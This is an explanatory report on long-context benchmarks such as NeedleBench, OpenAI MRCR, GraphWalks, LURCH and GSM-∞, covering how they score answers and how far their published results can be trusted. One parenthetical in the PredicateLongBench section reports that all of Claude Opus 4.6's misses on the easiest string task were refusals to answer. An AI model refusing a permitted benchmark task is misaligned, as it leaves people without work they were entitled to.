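MLRBench, a benchmark by Hengle and colleagues, applies this design in English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. It uses seven bAbI tasks: two on simple retrieval, two on linking facts, two on counting or listing things, and the one on uncertain answers. They presented it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, but mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024.

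When the model reasoned step by step, its average accuracy across all languages fell from 59.8% with no filler to 25.3% at 128,000 tokens. This is a 58% relative loss, although the paper's text gives the loss as 95%. Hengle and colleagues define the effective context window as the longest input at which a model keeps at least 70% of its accuracy without filler, which is 16,000 tokens here. The same model has an effective length of 32,000 tokens on RULER. By BABILong's standard of 85% accuracy, it would have no effective length on MLRBench, because its accuracy is below 85% even without filler.

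The paper reports that accuracy falls faster in languages more distant from English, but its averages only weakly support this. Using prompts alone, the model's score fell from 56.2% at 4,000 tokens to 43.1% at 32,000 and above in English, and from 35.5% to 27.4% in Chinese. Chinese started much lower, but the relative drop was about 23% in both languages.

Some of the difference in starting level may come from the translation. The team translated each sentence and each answer separately with Google Translate, without a human translator. In the sample item in the 2025 version of Hengle and colleagues' paper, the Chinese story calls the hallway *zoulang* (corridor), but the expected answer is *menting* (entrance hall). The Arabic version has a similar mismatch. A model that correctly repeated the story's word for the hallway would get no credit. The stories use six places, so if this mismatch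 runs through the whole dataset, it could affect about one in six questions about location.

### When every sentence is a needle

All these stories still contain a lot of text that a model can ignore. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task designed to have none, the Ancestral Trace Challenge. It consists of statements about who is whose parent, grandparent or child, in random order and with random names. The model might have to name a person's eldest ancestor or say how many generations separate two people, and missing one statement can break the chain of relationships it needs to answer.

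A small example might state that Ruth is Omar's mother, Lena is Ivan's daughter, and Omar is Lena's father's father. To find Lena's eldest ancestor, the model starts with Lena and finds her father, Ivan, and her grandfather, Omar. Omar's mother is Ruth, so the answer is Ruth. The real items have between 2 and 512 statements.

The inputs are short because they contain no filler. An item with 64 statements is about 1,500 tokens long, and one with 512 is about 9,600. Li and colleagues report the largest number of statements at which a model still answers at least half the questions correctly, rather than an effective length in tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 256. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 64, and its o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 32. Most of the other models, which were smaller or older, reached 8 or fewer.

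NeedleBench also has tasks that hide two to five statements about family relationships in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Llama 3.1 70B scored above 99% when it only had to retrieve needles, but 18% when it had to reason from them. Gemma 3 27B had the best reasoning score, 48%, but it was also far more reliable at retrieval than at reasoning.

### How small errors add up

A simple calculation explains why long chains are so much harder than single facts. If a model completes each hop correctly with probability $p$, and errors on different hops are independent, it completes all $n$ hops with probability

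$$P(n) = p^n.$$

A model that gets each hop right 98% of the time completes a 20-hop chain with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Its accuracy would be above RULER's 85.6% threshold for chains of up to seven hops, but below it for longer ones. To get 90% of 20-hop chains right, a model would need about 99.5% accuracy on each hop.

Long chains also magnify small differences between models. Two models that find single facts 98% and 99% of the time are hard to tell apart on a needle test. On a chain of 64 hops, they would succeed about 27% and 53% of the time.

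Errors are unlikely to be independent. Some items are harder than others, perhaps because two names look alike, and a model that makes one error on such an item is likely to make another. This makes long chains succeed more often than the average error rate suggests. Suppose a model gets 99% of hops right on half the items and 97% on the other half. Its average is 98%, but it completes 15% of 128-hop chains, twice the 7.5% that the formula gives for a uniform 98%. A model that checks its work may also correct an early mistake before it affects the final answer.

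Other kinds of dependence can make accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts. A model may become more error-prone as the chain gets longer, or stop partway. Li and colleagues examined about a tenth of the errors on their challenge, all from questions about the eldest ancestor. In 60% of them, the model had stopped and declared that it could infer nothing more, although the next clue was in the text, which they call "under-thinking". The formula would still hold if the chance of stopping were the same at every hop, but not if it grows with the number of hops already done.

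The NeedleBench scores allow a rough check. Doubling the number of independent hops squares the probability of success, so a model's score with 32 statements gives a prediction for 64, 128 and 256, as long as the number of hops grows in proportion to the number of statements. The predictions are in brackets:

| Model | 32 statements | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 62.5% (56%) | 37.5% (32%) | 2.5% (10%) |
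| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 40% (46%) | 15% (21%) | 7.5% (4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 90% (95%) | 70% (90%) | 65% (82%) |
| o3-mini | 82.5% | 30% (68%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (21%) |

GPT-4.1 and Claude follow the predicted curve quite closely. All the scores are multiples of 2.5 points, so each cell probably covers about 40 questions and has a standard error of up to eight points. The two models' deviations from the curve could therefore be chance. DeepSeek-R1 falls faster than predicted, but its prediction depends heavily on the starting score. If its true success rate with 32 statements were 92% instead of 97.5%, the formula would give 85%, 72% and 51%, much closer to the scores Li and colleagues measured.

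The prediction fails for o3-mini at any plausible starting score. The model answered most questions correctly when the input was about 1,000 tokens long, but none at 2,700. This sharp drop could come from the model stopping early or from a limit on how much it writes before answering. Input length is an unlikely cause, since 2,700 tokens is a tiny fraction of the model's context window.

Even the close fit for GPT-4.1 and Claude doesn't prove that their errors were independent. Variation between items flattens the curve, and an error rate that rises along the chain steepens it. Together, these effects can produce a curve much like that of independent errors at a constant rate.

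## How do OpenAI MRCR and GraphWalks work, and how should their scores be read?

All three models in the GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI released in April 2025, passed the plain needle test at every depth and length up to a million tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* points out that few real tasks are as simple as finding one obvious needle, and OpenAI published two harder tests along with the models. In OpenAI MRCR, the model has to reproduce one of several replies to identical requests. In GraphWalks, it has to follow links through a graph that fills the context. GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% on the easiest version of OpenAI MRCR at a million tokens, and 19.0% on the main GraphWalks task above 128,000 tokens.

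OpenAI has since reported scores on one or both tests for at least five later generations of its models, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The scoring rules, length ranges and model settings have all changed over that time, so the results are not a simple record of progress.

### Finding the third poem about tapirs

OpenAI MRCR uses the same kind of generated conversation as Google's original task. Two, four or eight of the user's requests are identical, for example "write a poem about tapirs", and at the end the model must return a particular reply, such as the third.

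EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*, a documentation page for benchmarking software, shows parts of one item. The item has 772 messages and 146,252 tokens, and it opens with a solved example. Only two of the requests are needles. The model must copy one reply in full, a set of verses about agreements that is nearly 2,000 characters long. That reply is message 721, about 93% of the way through.

The question also contains a random string of characters, which the model must put at the start of its answer. Mai and Attia give this example: "Prepend aYooSG8CQg to the 2nd (1 indexed) poem about tapirs". A reply without the string scores zero even if it reproduces the poem perfectly, so the score depends partly on whether a model follows a formatting instruction after reading several hundred messages.

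If the string is there, a function in the Python programming language called SequenceMatcher compares the reply with the correct text. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then does the same with whatever is left on either side of that run, and so on. If $M$ is the number of matched characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both texts, the score is

$$\frac{2M}{T}.$$

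If 60 characters match in two texts of 100 characters each, the score is $120/200 = 0.6$. Identical texts score 1.

This rule can give a wrong answer a high score. Suppose the right poem is the single line "the rain fell on the hill" and the model returns a different poem, "the rain fell on the town". Both lines have 25 characters and share the first 21, so the wrong poem scores $42/50 = 0.84$.

Real wrong answers usually earn much less, because two separately written poems seldom share most of a line. In texts of 200 characters or more, SequenceMatcher's default setting also doesn't start a match from very common characters, which limits the credit for letters that match by chance. But stock phrases still earn credit, such as "this email finds you well" and "Best regards" in the email about horses in EvalScope's sample. If two 1,000-character emails share 150 characters of such phrases,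 returning the wrong one scores 0.15.

OpenAI calls the average over all items the mean match ratio. It isn't the share of questions that the model got right. If a model answers a share $c$ of the items perfectly and its other replies earn an average of $w$, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,w.$$

A score of 73.8% would mean that the model returned the right text about 67% of the time if $w = 0.2$, or 73.8% of the time if $w = 0$. The difference between these rates shrinks as scores approach 100%, because fewer wrong replies earn partial credit.

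The score a model can get by guessing among the needles depends on how many there are. A model that finds both replies in a two-needle item, copies one at random and adds the prefix will score at least 50% on average. GPT-4.1 scored only slightly better, with 57.2% on two needles at 128K. GPT-4o scored 31.9% and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 22.1%. These two scores are too low to come only from confusing the first poem with the second, so on many items the models must have failed to find either one, copied badly or left out the prefix. With eight needles, guessing among the eight replies earns only 12.5% plus partial credit, so a middling score is more informative.

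### Two tests called version 2

OpenAI later found that about 5% of the items had wrong answers in the key and corrected them in a second version, as its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* describes. In the first version, a perfect model would have lost most of the credit for those items. If it lost 80% of the credit on each and the errors were evenly spread, the highest possible score was about 96%.

That may affect GPT-5's score. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page that collects published scores, lists GPT-5 at 95.2% on two needles at 128K and the next model at 76.1%. If GPT-5 was tested on the uncorrected items, it had probably reached the highest score possible, and the missing five points were due to errors in the answer key.

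The MRCR v2 in Google DeepMind's catalogue is a different test from OpenAI's, because it revises Google's original task, while OpenAI's version 2 corrects OpenAI's own dataset. The name was already ambiguous before the second versions appeared. Mai and Attia collected published results and found that developers had used several versions of MRCR, and that Google had scored Gemini 2.0 on an internal one that outside researchers couldn't obtain. Gemini and GPT scores on "MRCR v2" can therefore come from different conversations, and the difference between them is weak evidence of which model is better.

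### Following links through a graph

GraphWalks fills the context with a directed graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way links. The nodes have hexadecimal names, made from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.

The main task is a breadth-first search (BFS). The model starts at a given node, finds every node that is one link away, then every new node that is one link further, and so on. It has to return all the nodes at a certain depth. Here is a small graph with shortened names:

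```
0c -> 92
e1 -> d4
7f -> 5b
a3 -> 0c
92 -> 7f
0c -> c8
7f -> e1
a3 -> 7f
0c -> 5b
```

Starting from a3, the model reaches 0c and 7f at depth 1. From 0c it reaches 92, c8 and 5b, and from 7f it reaches 5b again and e1. The answer for depth 2 is 92, c8, 5b and e1. The link from 92 leads back to 7f, but 7f stays at depth 1 because a node belongs to the depth at which the search first reaches it. Only d4 is at depth 3.

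The other task is to find a node's parents, meaning all the nodes that link to it. In this graph, the parents of 5b are 7f and 0c. Finding them takes only one hop, so the task is more like RULER's task of finding several values for one key than its task of tracing chains of variables.

OpenAI says it uses GraphWalks as well as OpenAI MRCR because a model or a person could in theory solve an MRCR item in one read-through, by keeping count of the poems about tapirs. GraphWalks is meant to prevent this. In the small graph, the link from 0c to 92 comes before the link from a3 to 0c. Someone reading from the top doesn't yet know that 0c matters, so they have to return to the first line later or remember every link along the way. This argument applies to BFS but not to parent-finding, because someone who knows the target in advance can find its parents in a single pass.

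Because the graph fills the context, a longer item has a larger graph. The links irrelevant to the question serve as filler, but they look exactly like the relevant ones. RULER has similar tasks, in which the whole haystack consists of needles.

OpenAI's more recent results for BFS use the F1 score, which penalises both missing nodes and wrong ones. If the model returns $A$ nodes, the right answer has $B$ nodes, and $C$ nodes are in both sets, then

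$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{A+B}.$$

Like the string score, this is twice the overlap divided by the combined size. Suppose a model asked for depth 2 answers 92, c8, 5b and d4. It has three of the four right nodes and a wrong one that is a step too far away, so its score is $6/8 = 0.75$.

Mistakes early in a search tend to lower the score more than later ones. If the model misses the link from 0c to 92, it returns the other three nodes and scores $6/7$, or about 0.86. If it misses the link from a3 to 0c, it never reaches 92 or c8 but still finds 5b and e1 by way of 7f, so it scores $4/6$, or about 0.67. Because F1 gives partial credit, small errors lower the score less than they would if only complete answers counted.

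### Faults in the scoring of GraphWalks

Anthropic found two problems with GraphWalks and corrected them before reporting scores for its own models. One concerned questions whose right answer is an empty set. In the small graph, for example, a3 has no parents. A model that correctly returns nothing has $A = B = C = 0$, and the F1 formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the scoring program treats that as zero, no model can earn credit on the item. If 5% of the items were like this, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

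The other problem was an ambiguous instruction about depth. A request for the nodes found by a search "to depth 2" could mean only the nodes at depth 2 or all the nodes up to that depth. In the example, a model that returned all the nodes up to depth 2 would add 0c and 7f to the four correct nodes. It would score $8/10 = 0.8$ despite following every link correctly. A clearer instruction could raise its score without any change in the model.

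In OpenAI's own results up to 128K, two models scored lower on finding parents than on BFS, although finding parents ought to be easier. GPT-5.2 scored 89.0% on parents and 94.0% on BFS, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.8% and 93.0%. Questions with empty answers could have lowered the parent scores, if they were more common in that task.

A stricter scoring rule could also explain it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* labels its parent scores "accuracy", but not its BFS scores. It gives GPT-5.4 a score of 32.4% on parents between 256K and 1M tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives the same model F1 scores of 82.8% at 256K and 44.4% at 1M. An average over the range should fall between the scores at its two ends, but 32.4% is below both. Accuracy probably counts only answers that get the whole set right. Under that rule, a model that finds three of four parents and adds a wrong one scores zero, while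 its F1 score is 0.75.

Some items in the 1M subset exceed Anthropic's public length limit, so outsiders can't run them or fully check a score that includes them. A developer that leaves them out tests its model on a somewhat shorter and probably easier set.

### The scores since GPT-4.1

By the launch of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI was reporting its main results on eight needles. The table shows the scores it reported on version 2, with columns for input length in tokens. A dash means the launch announcements cited here give no figure.

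| Model | 4K–8K | 64K–128K | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.3% | 36.0% | 29.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 85.6% | 77.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 86.0% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.1 lost about a third of the credit even when the conversation was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long. It had trouble telling eight identical requests apart at that length, and its scores fell further in longer conversations. GPT-5.2 almost eliminated the short-range failures, but the number of needles still affected its scores at greater lengths. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 came close to 100% with four needles at up to 256K tokens, but scored 77.0% with eight needles in the longest range.

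The next improvements were mostly at long range. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same up to 128K, but GPT-5.5 scored twice as high in the longest range. GPT-5.6 Sol then gained ten points between 256K and 512K and nothing above that. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3% in those two ranges, so the hardest published version of the test can measure little further progress. OpenAI lists no scores on this test for the Anthropic and Google models it compares with GPT-6 Astra elsewhere in the announcement.

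GraphWalks has been harder to master. These are scores on the BFS task:

| Model | Up to 128K | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 72.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 73.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 90.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 91.1% | 79.4% |

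GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of a model that can do the task on shorter inputs but fails on much longer ones. It scored 93.0% on inputs of up to 128K tokens but produced almost nothing useful at 1M. Two generations later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.1% at 1M.

Anthropic reported the 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with 97.5% for finding parents in the same 1M subset. The 18-point gap fits the structure of the two tasks, since a model that finds almost every link pointing to one node can still miss nodes when it has to start several new searches from each result.

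OpenAI reports the same 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5 in a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI copied that figure from Anthropic and scored its own model by the original rules, the two-point difference could come entirely from Anthropic's corrections. The rise from 9.4% to 77.1% is far too large for those corrections to explain.

The two tests also rank models differently. At the longest inputs, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on OpenAI MRCR and 45.4% on BFS. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, scored 41.3% and 51.2%. So GPT-5.5 was 33 points better at returning the right reply, and Luna was 6 points better at tracing links. A general ability to use long inputs can't account for both results, and a buyer who looked at only one test could easily pick the wrong model. (OpenAI lists exactly 41.3% for Luna in both of the longer ranges of OpenAI MRCR, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Luna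 would remain far behind GPT-5.5 if either figure were roughly right.)

### Length ranges and averages

OpenAI sorts the conversations into ranges by length and averages the results within each range. A score of 96.3% at "512K–1M" therefore gives conversations just over half a million tokens long as much weight as those near a million, and shouldn't be read as a score at a million tokens.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it reported a BFS score of 21.4% for all inputs between 256K and 1M. In the later announcement of GPT-5.5, it listed GPT-5.4 at 62.5% for 256K and 9.4% for 1M. Both reports can be correct, but 21.4% doesn't describe the model well at either length.

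Averages over wider ranges can hide more. Across all eight ranges of OpenAI MRCR, from 4K to 1M, GPT-5.4 averages 79.5% and GPT-5.5 averages 88.0%. That is a lead of 8.5 points, but in the longest range GPT-5.5 leads by 37. The average hides this because each range is twice as long as the one before, so five of the eight lie at or below 128K, where both models do well.

The units can be misleading too. In these results, 256K means $256 \times 1{,}024$, or 262,144 tokens, and by the same convention 1M means 1,048,576. OpenAI's published input limit for GPT-6 Astra is 922,000 tokens, so the longest conversations in the top range are too long for the public service, although they may fit in the research environment that OpenAI says it used for some of its tests. As with GraphWalks, outsiders may be unable to repeat the whole measurement.

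Companies also count tokens differently. EvalScope groups conversations by length using o200k_base, one of OpenAI's schemes for dividing text into tokens. Another company's scheme might divide the same conversation into 20% more tokens, so a conversation of 900,000 tokens would become one of 1,080,000 and exceed a one-million-token limit. Counts are particularly likely to differ for text made of random hexadecimal names, because the schemes are designed mainly to represent ordinary words in few tokens.

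Mai and Attia avoided favouring one company's tokenizer by counting the stretches of text between spaces, which are roughly words. Their limit of 128,000 therefore allows more text than 128,000 tokens would, so the same conversation can count as under 128K in one set of results and over it in another. For example, EvalScope's sample conversation has 708,925 characters. At six characters a word, including the space, that is about 118,000 words, which is within Mai and Attia's limit. OpenAI's count of 146,252 tokens puts it in the range from 128K to 256K.

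### Reasoning effort

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much they reason. Written reasoning should help with GraphWalks, because a model can list the nodes at depth 1, look up the links from each, and continue from its own notes. In OpenAI MRCR, it can list the poems about tapirs in order before copying one.

Writing out reasoning steps before answering didn't always help. Among the models that OpenAI compared in April 2025, GPT-4.5, which answers directly, had the best score on GraphWalks BFS problems up to 128K tokens. The reasoning model o1 scored ten points lower, about the same as GPT-4.1. Later models are probably better at using written steps on long inputs, but the published scores don't isolate that effect, since the models differ in many other ways.

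OpenAI has usually run these tests at the highest reasoning effort setting available. For GPT-5.2 that was "xhigh", which GPT-5.1 didn't have, so some of the improvement between them may come from extra computation. Someone who runs either model at a lower setting shouldn't expect the published score.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the rule and reports the highest score at any effort setting, which favours lucky results. Suppose a model's true score is 90% at each of four settings, and each measurement has a standard error of three points. If the errors are independent, the best of the four measurements will average about 93%. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the model is tested on the same items at every setting, and an unusually easy set raises all four scores together.

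### Sampling error

Small differences between models can also be due to chance. EvalScope lists 2,400 items in OpenAI MRCR. If they are evenly divided among three needle counts and eight length ranges, each combination has 100. On 100 pass-or-fail items, the measured score of a model whose true score is 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. For the same average score, partial credit can reduce this error but not increase it, because some results fall between 0 and 1.

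By this estimate, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the longest range, 74.0% against 73.8%, is too small to be meaningful. The ten-point gain between 256K and 512K is about twice its standard error, so it's probably real but could be much larger or smaller. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 22.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol in the longest range is nearly five times its standard error, which is too large for luck or the choice of the best setting to plausibly explain.

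These calculations treat each model's items as a separate random sample. In fact, the models presumably face the same conversations, which leaves a visible pattern in the results. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all did worse between 8K and 16K than between 16K and 32K:

| Model | 4K–8K | 8K–16K | 16K–32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 93.0% | 96.5% |

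The middle range probably happens to contain harder conversations, or some remaining errors in the answer key, since three models are unlikely to all find 12,000 tokens harder to read than 24,000. Models compared in the same range face the same conversations and the same key, so those comparisons are more trustworthy than these standard errors suggest. Comparisons between ranges are less trustworthy, and a dip or rise of five points along a curve may have nothing to do with length.

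Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If GPT-6 Astra answered 100 conversations between 256K and 512K tokens without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly.

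## What makes a task hard, apart from its length?

GPT-5.5 did much better on OpenAI MRCR than on GraphWalks' search task at similar lengths, so something other than length must have made the search harder. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) propose two properties that could explain such gaps: scope, which is how much information a task requires, and dispersion, which is how hard that information is to find. They argue that researchers who sort tasks by length alone draw conclusions about one kind of task from results on another.

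Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because one easily found figure answers it. Counting the article's syllables requires reading all of it, so the scope is large, but the dispersion stays low because nothing is hidden. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy requires at least two passages, which raises the dispersion. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage has both large scope and high dispersion.

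Goldman and colleagues consider information harder to find when the wording obscures it, when irrelevant text separates the pieces, or when it appears in fewer places. Few of the tasks they surveyed had both large scope and high dispersion. The tasks with the largest scope were artificial and had low dispersion, such as RULER's common-words task. They charted the tasks by scope and dispersion, but had no way to measure either and admit that the chart involves a good deal of subjective judgement.

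### Measuring scope, dispersion and depth

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turn these ideas into formulas and add a third measure, reasoning depth, which is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. They apply all three to LURCH, their benchmark of questions about long documents.

Suppose a document has $L$ tokens, of which $S$ belong to passages that help answer the question. Let $H$ be the distance in tokens from the start of the first of these passages to the end of the last. Then

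$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H-S}{L-S}.$$

Dispersion is therefore the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.

One LURCH question is which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. If a 100,000-token document gave the release year of *Bichunmoo* in tokens 20,001 to 20,250 and that of *Musa* in tokens 69,751 to 70,000, then $S$ would be 500 and $H$ would be 50,000, so the scope would be 0.5% and the dispersion $49{,}500/99{,}500$, or about 0.50. A model can look up the two years in either order, but it can't compare them until it has both, so the depth is 2.

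A third film, with its own 250-token passage between the other two, would raise the scope to 0.75%. The dispersion would hardly change, and the depth would still be 2, because the third lookup doesn't depend on the others. If the question were who directed the earliest film, the model would have to do another lookup after the comparison, so the depth would be 3.

These formulas capture only part of what Goldman and colleagues described. The formula for dispersion depends almost entirely on the two outermost passages, so ten passages bunched at the start of a document and one at the end score about as high as eleven spread evenly. The formula also doesn't account for obscure wording or repetition. Goldman and colleagues used scope to mean the amount of information needed, but the formula measures it as a share of the document. Doubling a document's length with irrelevant text therefore halves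 the scope, although a reader still needs the same facts.

### What LURCH found

Qin and colleagues began with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and kept 6,550, drawn from 17 of those sources. The texts include novels, financial reports, scientific articles and chat histories, and run from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with a median of 103,000. The team left out synthetic texts such as BABILong's and any question that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without seeing the text. The median share of a text that is evidence is only 0.66%. About 65% of the questions require two or more dependent steps.

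The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. They then used a regression to estimate how scores change with each property when the others stay constant, along with the source of the question and the model. The table shows the estimated change when a property moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source:

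| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

The estimate for length is a little hard to interpret, because the regression holds scope constant and scope is a share of the text. A text twice as long with the same scope has twice as much evidence, so the estimate includes some of the effect of needing more evidence.

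The three new properties are only weakly correlated with performance, although Qin and colleagues call them "strongly negatively correlated" in their abstract. The evidence that the correlations exist is strong, since none of the intervals includes zero. But the average score was about 85%, and a typical difference in any one property changes it by only one or two points. Adding the three properties to a statistical model that already used the source, the language model and the length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%. Knowing the source alone reduced the error by 4.51% compared with predicting the same score for everything. Most of the difference in difficulty between questions therefore comes from something other than these three properties.

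Scope had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose scores rose by 1.55 points as scope increased, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.68. The way the team marked the evidence may have contributed. For sources that came without marked evidence, a Gemini model collected every passage that might be useful, and the team expanded each one to a whole paragraph or table. If a document states a fact in five places, all five can count towards the scope, although repetition makes the fact easier to find. This could weaken or reverse the effect of scope, but it doesn't explain why only one of the four models did better.

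The true effect of depth could be larger than the estimate. Qin and colleagues had two language models work out the steps behind each answer, and the two agreed on the exact depth for only 65.6% of questions. Errors in measuring depth usually make its effect look smaller. For the sources without marked evidence, the team kept only questions that Gemini 3.7 Flash answered correctly from the evidence alone in all three attempts, which removed many hard reasoning questions. In eight of the 17 sources, depth has the same value at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so those sources count as zero in the average. In the other nine, greater depth lowers scores by 3.02 points and greater length by 2.12.

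None of these figures shows cause and effect, because the researchers compared different questions instead of changing one property of the same question. For example, questions that need more evidence might also use harder vocabulary.

Qin and colleagues also report that questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than questions with an extreme value on just one. The 164 questions in the first group scored 5.4 points below the average for their source and model, and the 345 in the second scored 2.8 points below. The 2.6-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

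There is better evidence that length matters more when the relevant information is scattered through the text. Moving from a shorter to a longer text lowered scores by 1.13 points when dispersion was low and by 2.01 points when it was high. Experiments that vary only length measure its effect more directly.

### Adding steps

Researchers can't study long chains of reasoning with existing questions, because people rarely write questions that need them. Most problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, take three or four operations, and only 26 of its roughly 1,300 test problems take exactly eight. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a program to generate similar problems with any number of operations.

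The program first builds a graph of quantities and the arithmetic that connects them, then turns it into sentences about zoos, schools or film festivals. In a small problem of this kind, Pine Zoo might have 4 foxes, 3 more owls than foxes, and twice as many bears as owls, and the model is asked how many animals the zoo has. The counts are 4, 7 and 14, so the answer is 25, which takes four operations to reach. The step of adding the three counts isn't stated in the problem, so the model has to infer it from the question.

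The program makes the text longer by adding quantities that depend on the original ones but don't affect the answer. In this example, it could add that Lake Zoo has twice as many foxes as Pine Zoo has owls. The sentence looks relevant and mentions Pine Zoo, but the answer is still 25.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 models on problems without filler. The first two columns below show how many operations it took for accuracy to fall below 50% and below 10% on the hardest type of problem. The last column shows where accuracy would reach 10% if each operation had the same independent chance of error, as in the formula $p^n$. Under that formula, reaching 10% takes about 3.3 times as many operations as reaching 50%.

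| Model | Below 50% | Below 10% | 10% if errors were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 233 |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 166 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 17 | 20 |

Only the smallest model comes close to the constant rate. The others stay accurate for a while and then decline much faster than the formula predicts, a pattern Zhou and colleagues describe as an S-shaped curve. So these models either made more errors per operation on longer problems or ran into some other limit.

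The direction of the reasoning matters too. Some problems give a total and ask for one of its parts, so the model has to work backwards. At medium difficulty, 17 of the 18 models did worse on these problems than on those that can be worked forwards.

Filler changed the ranking of the models. Zhou and colleagues score a model by adding up its accuracy on problems with more and more operations, stopping when accuracy drops below 5%. Without filler, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3,606 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2,842. With enough filler to reach 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek fell to 935 and Gemini to 1,182. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek scored 314 and Gemini 813. DeepSeek was better at the arithmetic but much worse at keeping track of which sentences it needed.

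The kind of filler mattered. In one comparison at 8,000 tokens, when the filler was random or written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B did better with passages picked out by a search program than with the whole text. With GSM-∞'s own filler, the search program couldn't tell the relevant sentences from the rest. In Goldman and colleagues' terms, this filler makes the evidence more obscure, a difference that LURCH's measure of dispersion would not capture.

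### Changing the question, the decoys and the words

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) makes tasks harder without adding a chain of arithmetic. Its main task gives the model a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, roughly 128,000 tokens. The program that builds the list plants five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order and breaks up any other ordered run of five that occurs by chance. The model has to find the planted run. In an easier task, it looks for five neighbouring strings that each contain certain letters, so it can check each string on its own.

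These are some of the scores at high reasoning effort, from 100 items per task and with a limit of 16,000 tokens on each reply:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five strings with given letters | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| Find five strings in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the ordered five among eight scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
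| Find the ordered five with the decoys beside it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

(Claude's 13 misses on the first task were all refusals to answer.)

A model can stop as soon as it finds an ordered run of five, but to find the longest run it must check the whole list and remember the longest one so far. Asking for all matches instead of any one can lower scores even when the answer stays the same. Gemini's score on the easier task fell from 93% to 59% when the question asked for all matching sequences, although there was still only one. GPT-5.4's score fell by only two points.

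Scattering eight decoys through the list reduced Claude's score from 97% to 1%, a drop that is hard to explain. Each decoy is a run of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. Two of the 120 possible orders of five strings fit this description, so a random list of 26,000 strings already contains more than 400 such runs. Eight more shouldn't make the search much longer, so something else about the planted decoys, or about how the models responded to them, must have caused most of the drop.

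Jain and Velingker also ran the task on words from real documents, where the same number of decoys lowered scores much less. Claude's score fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%. So the near-zero scores on random strings aren't good evidence that decoys in general make these models fail.

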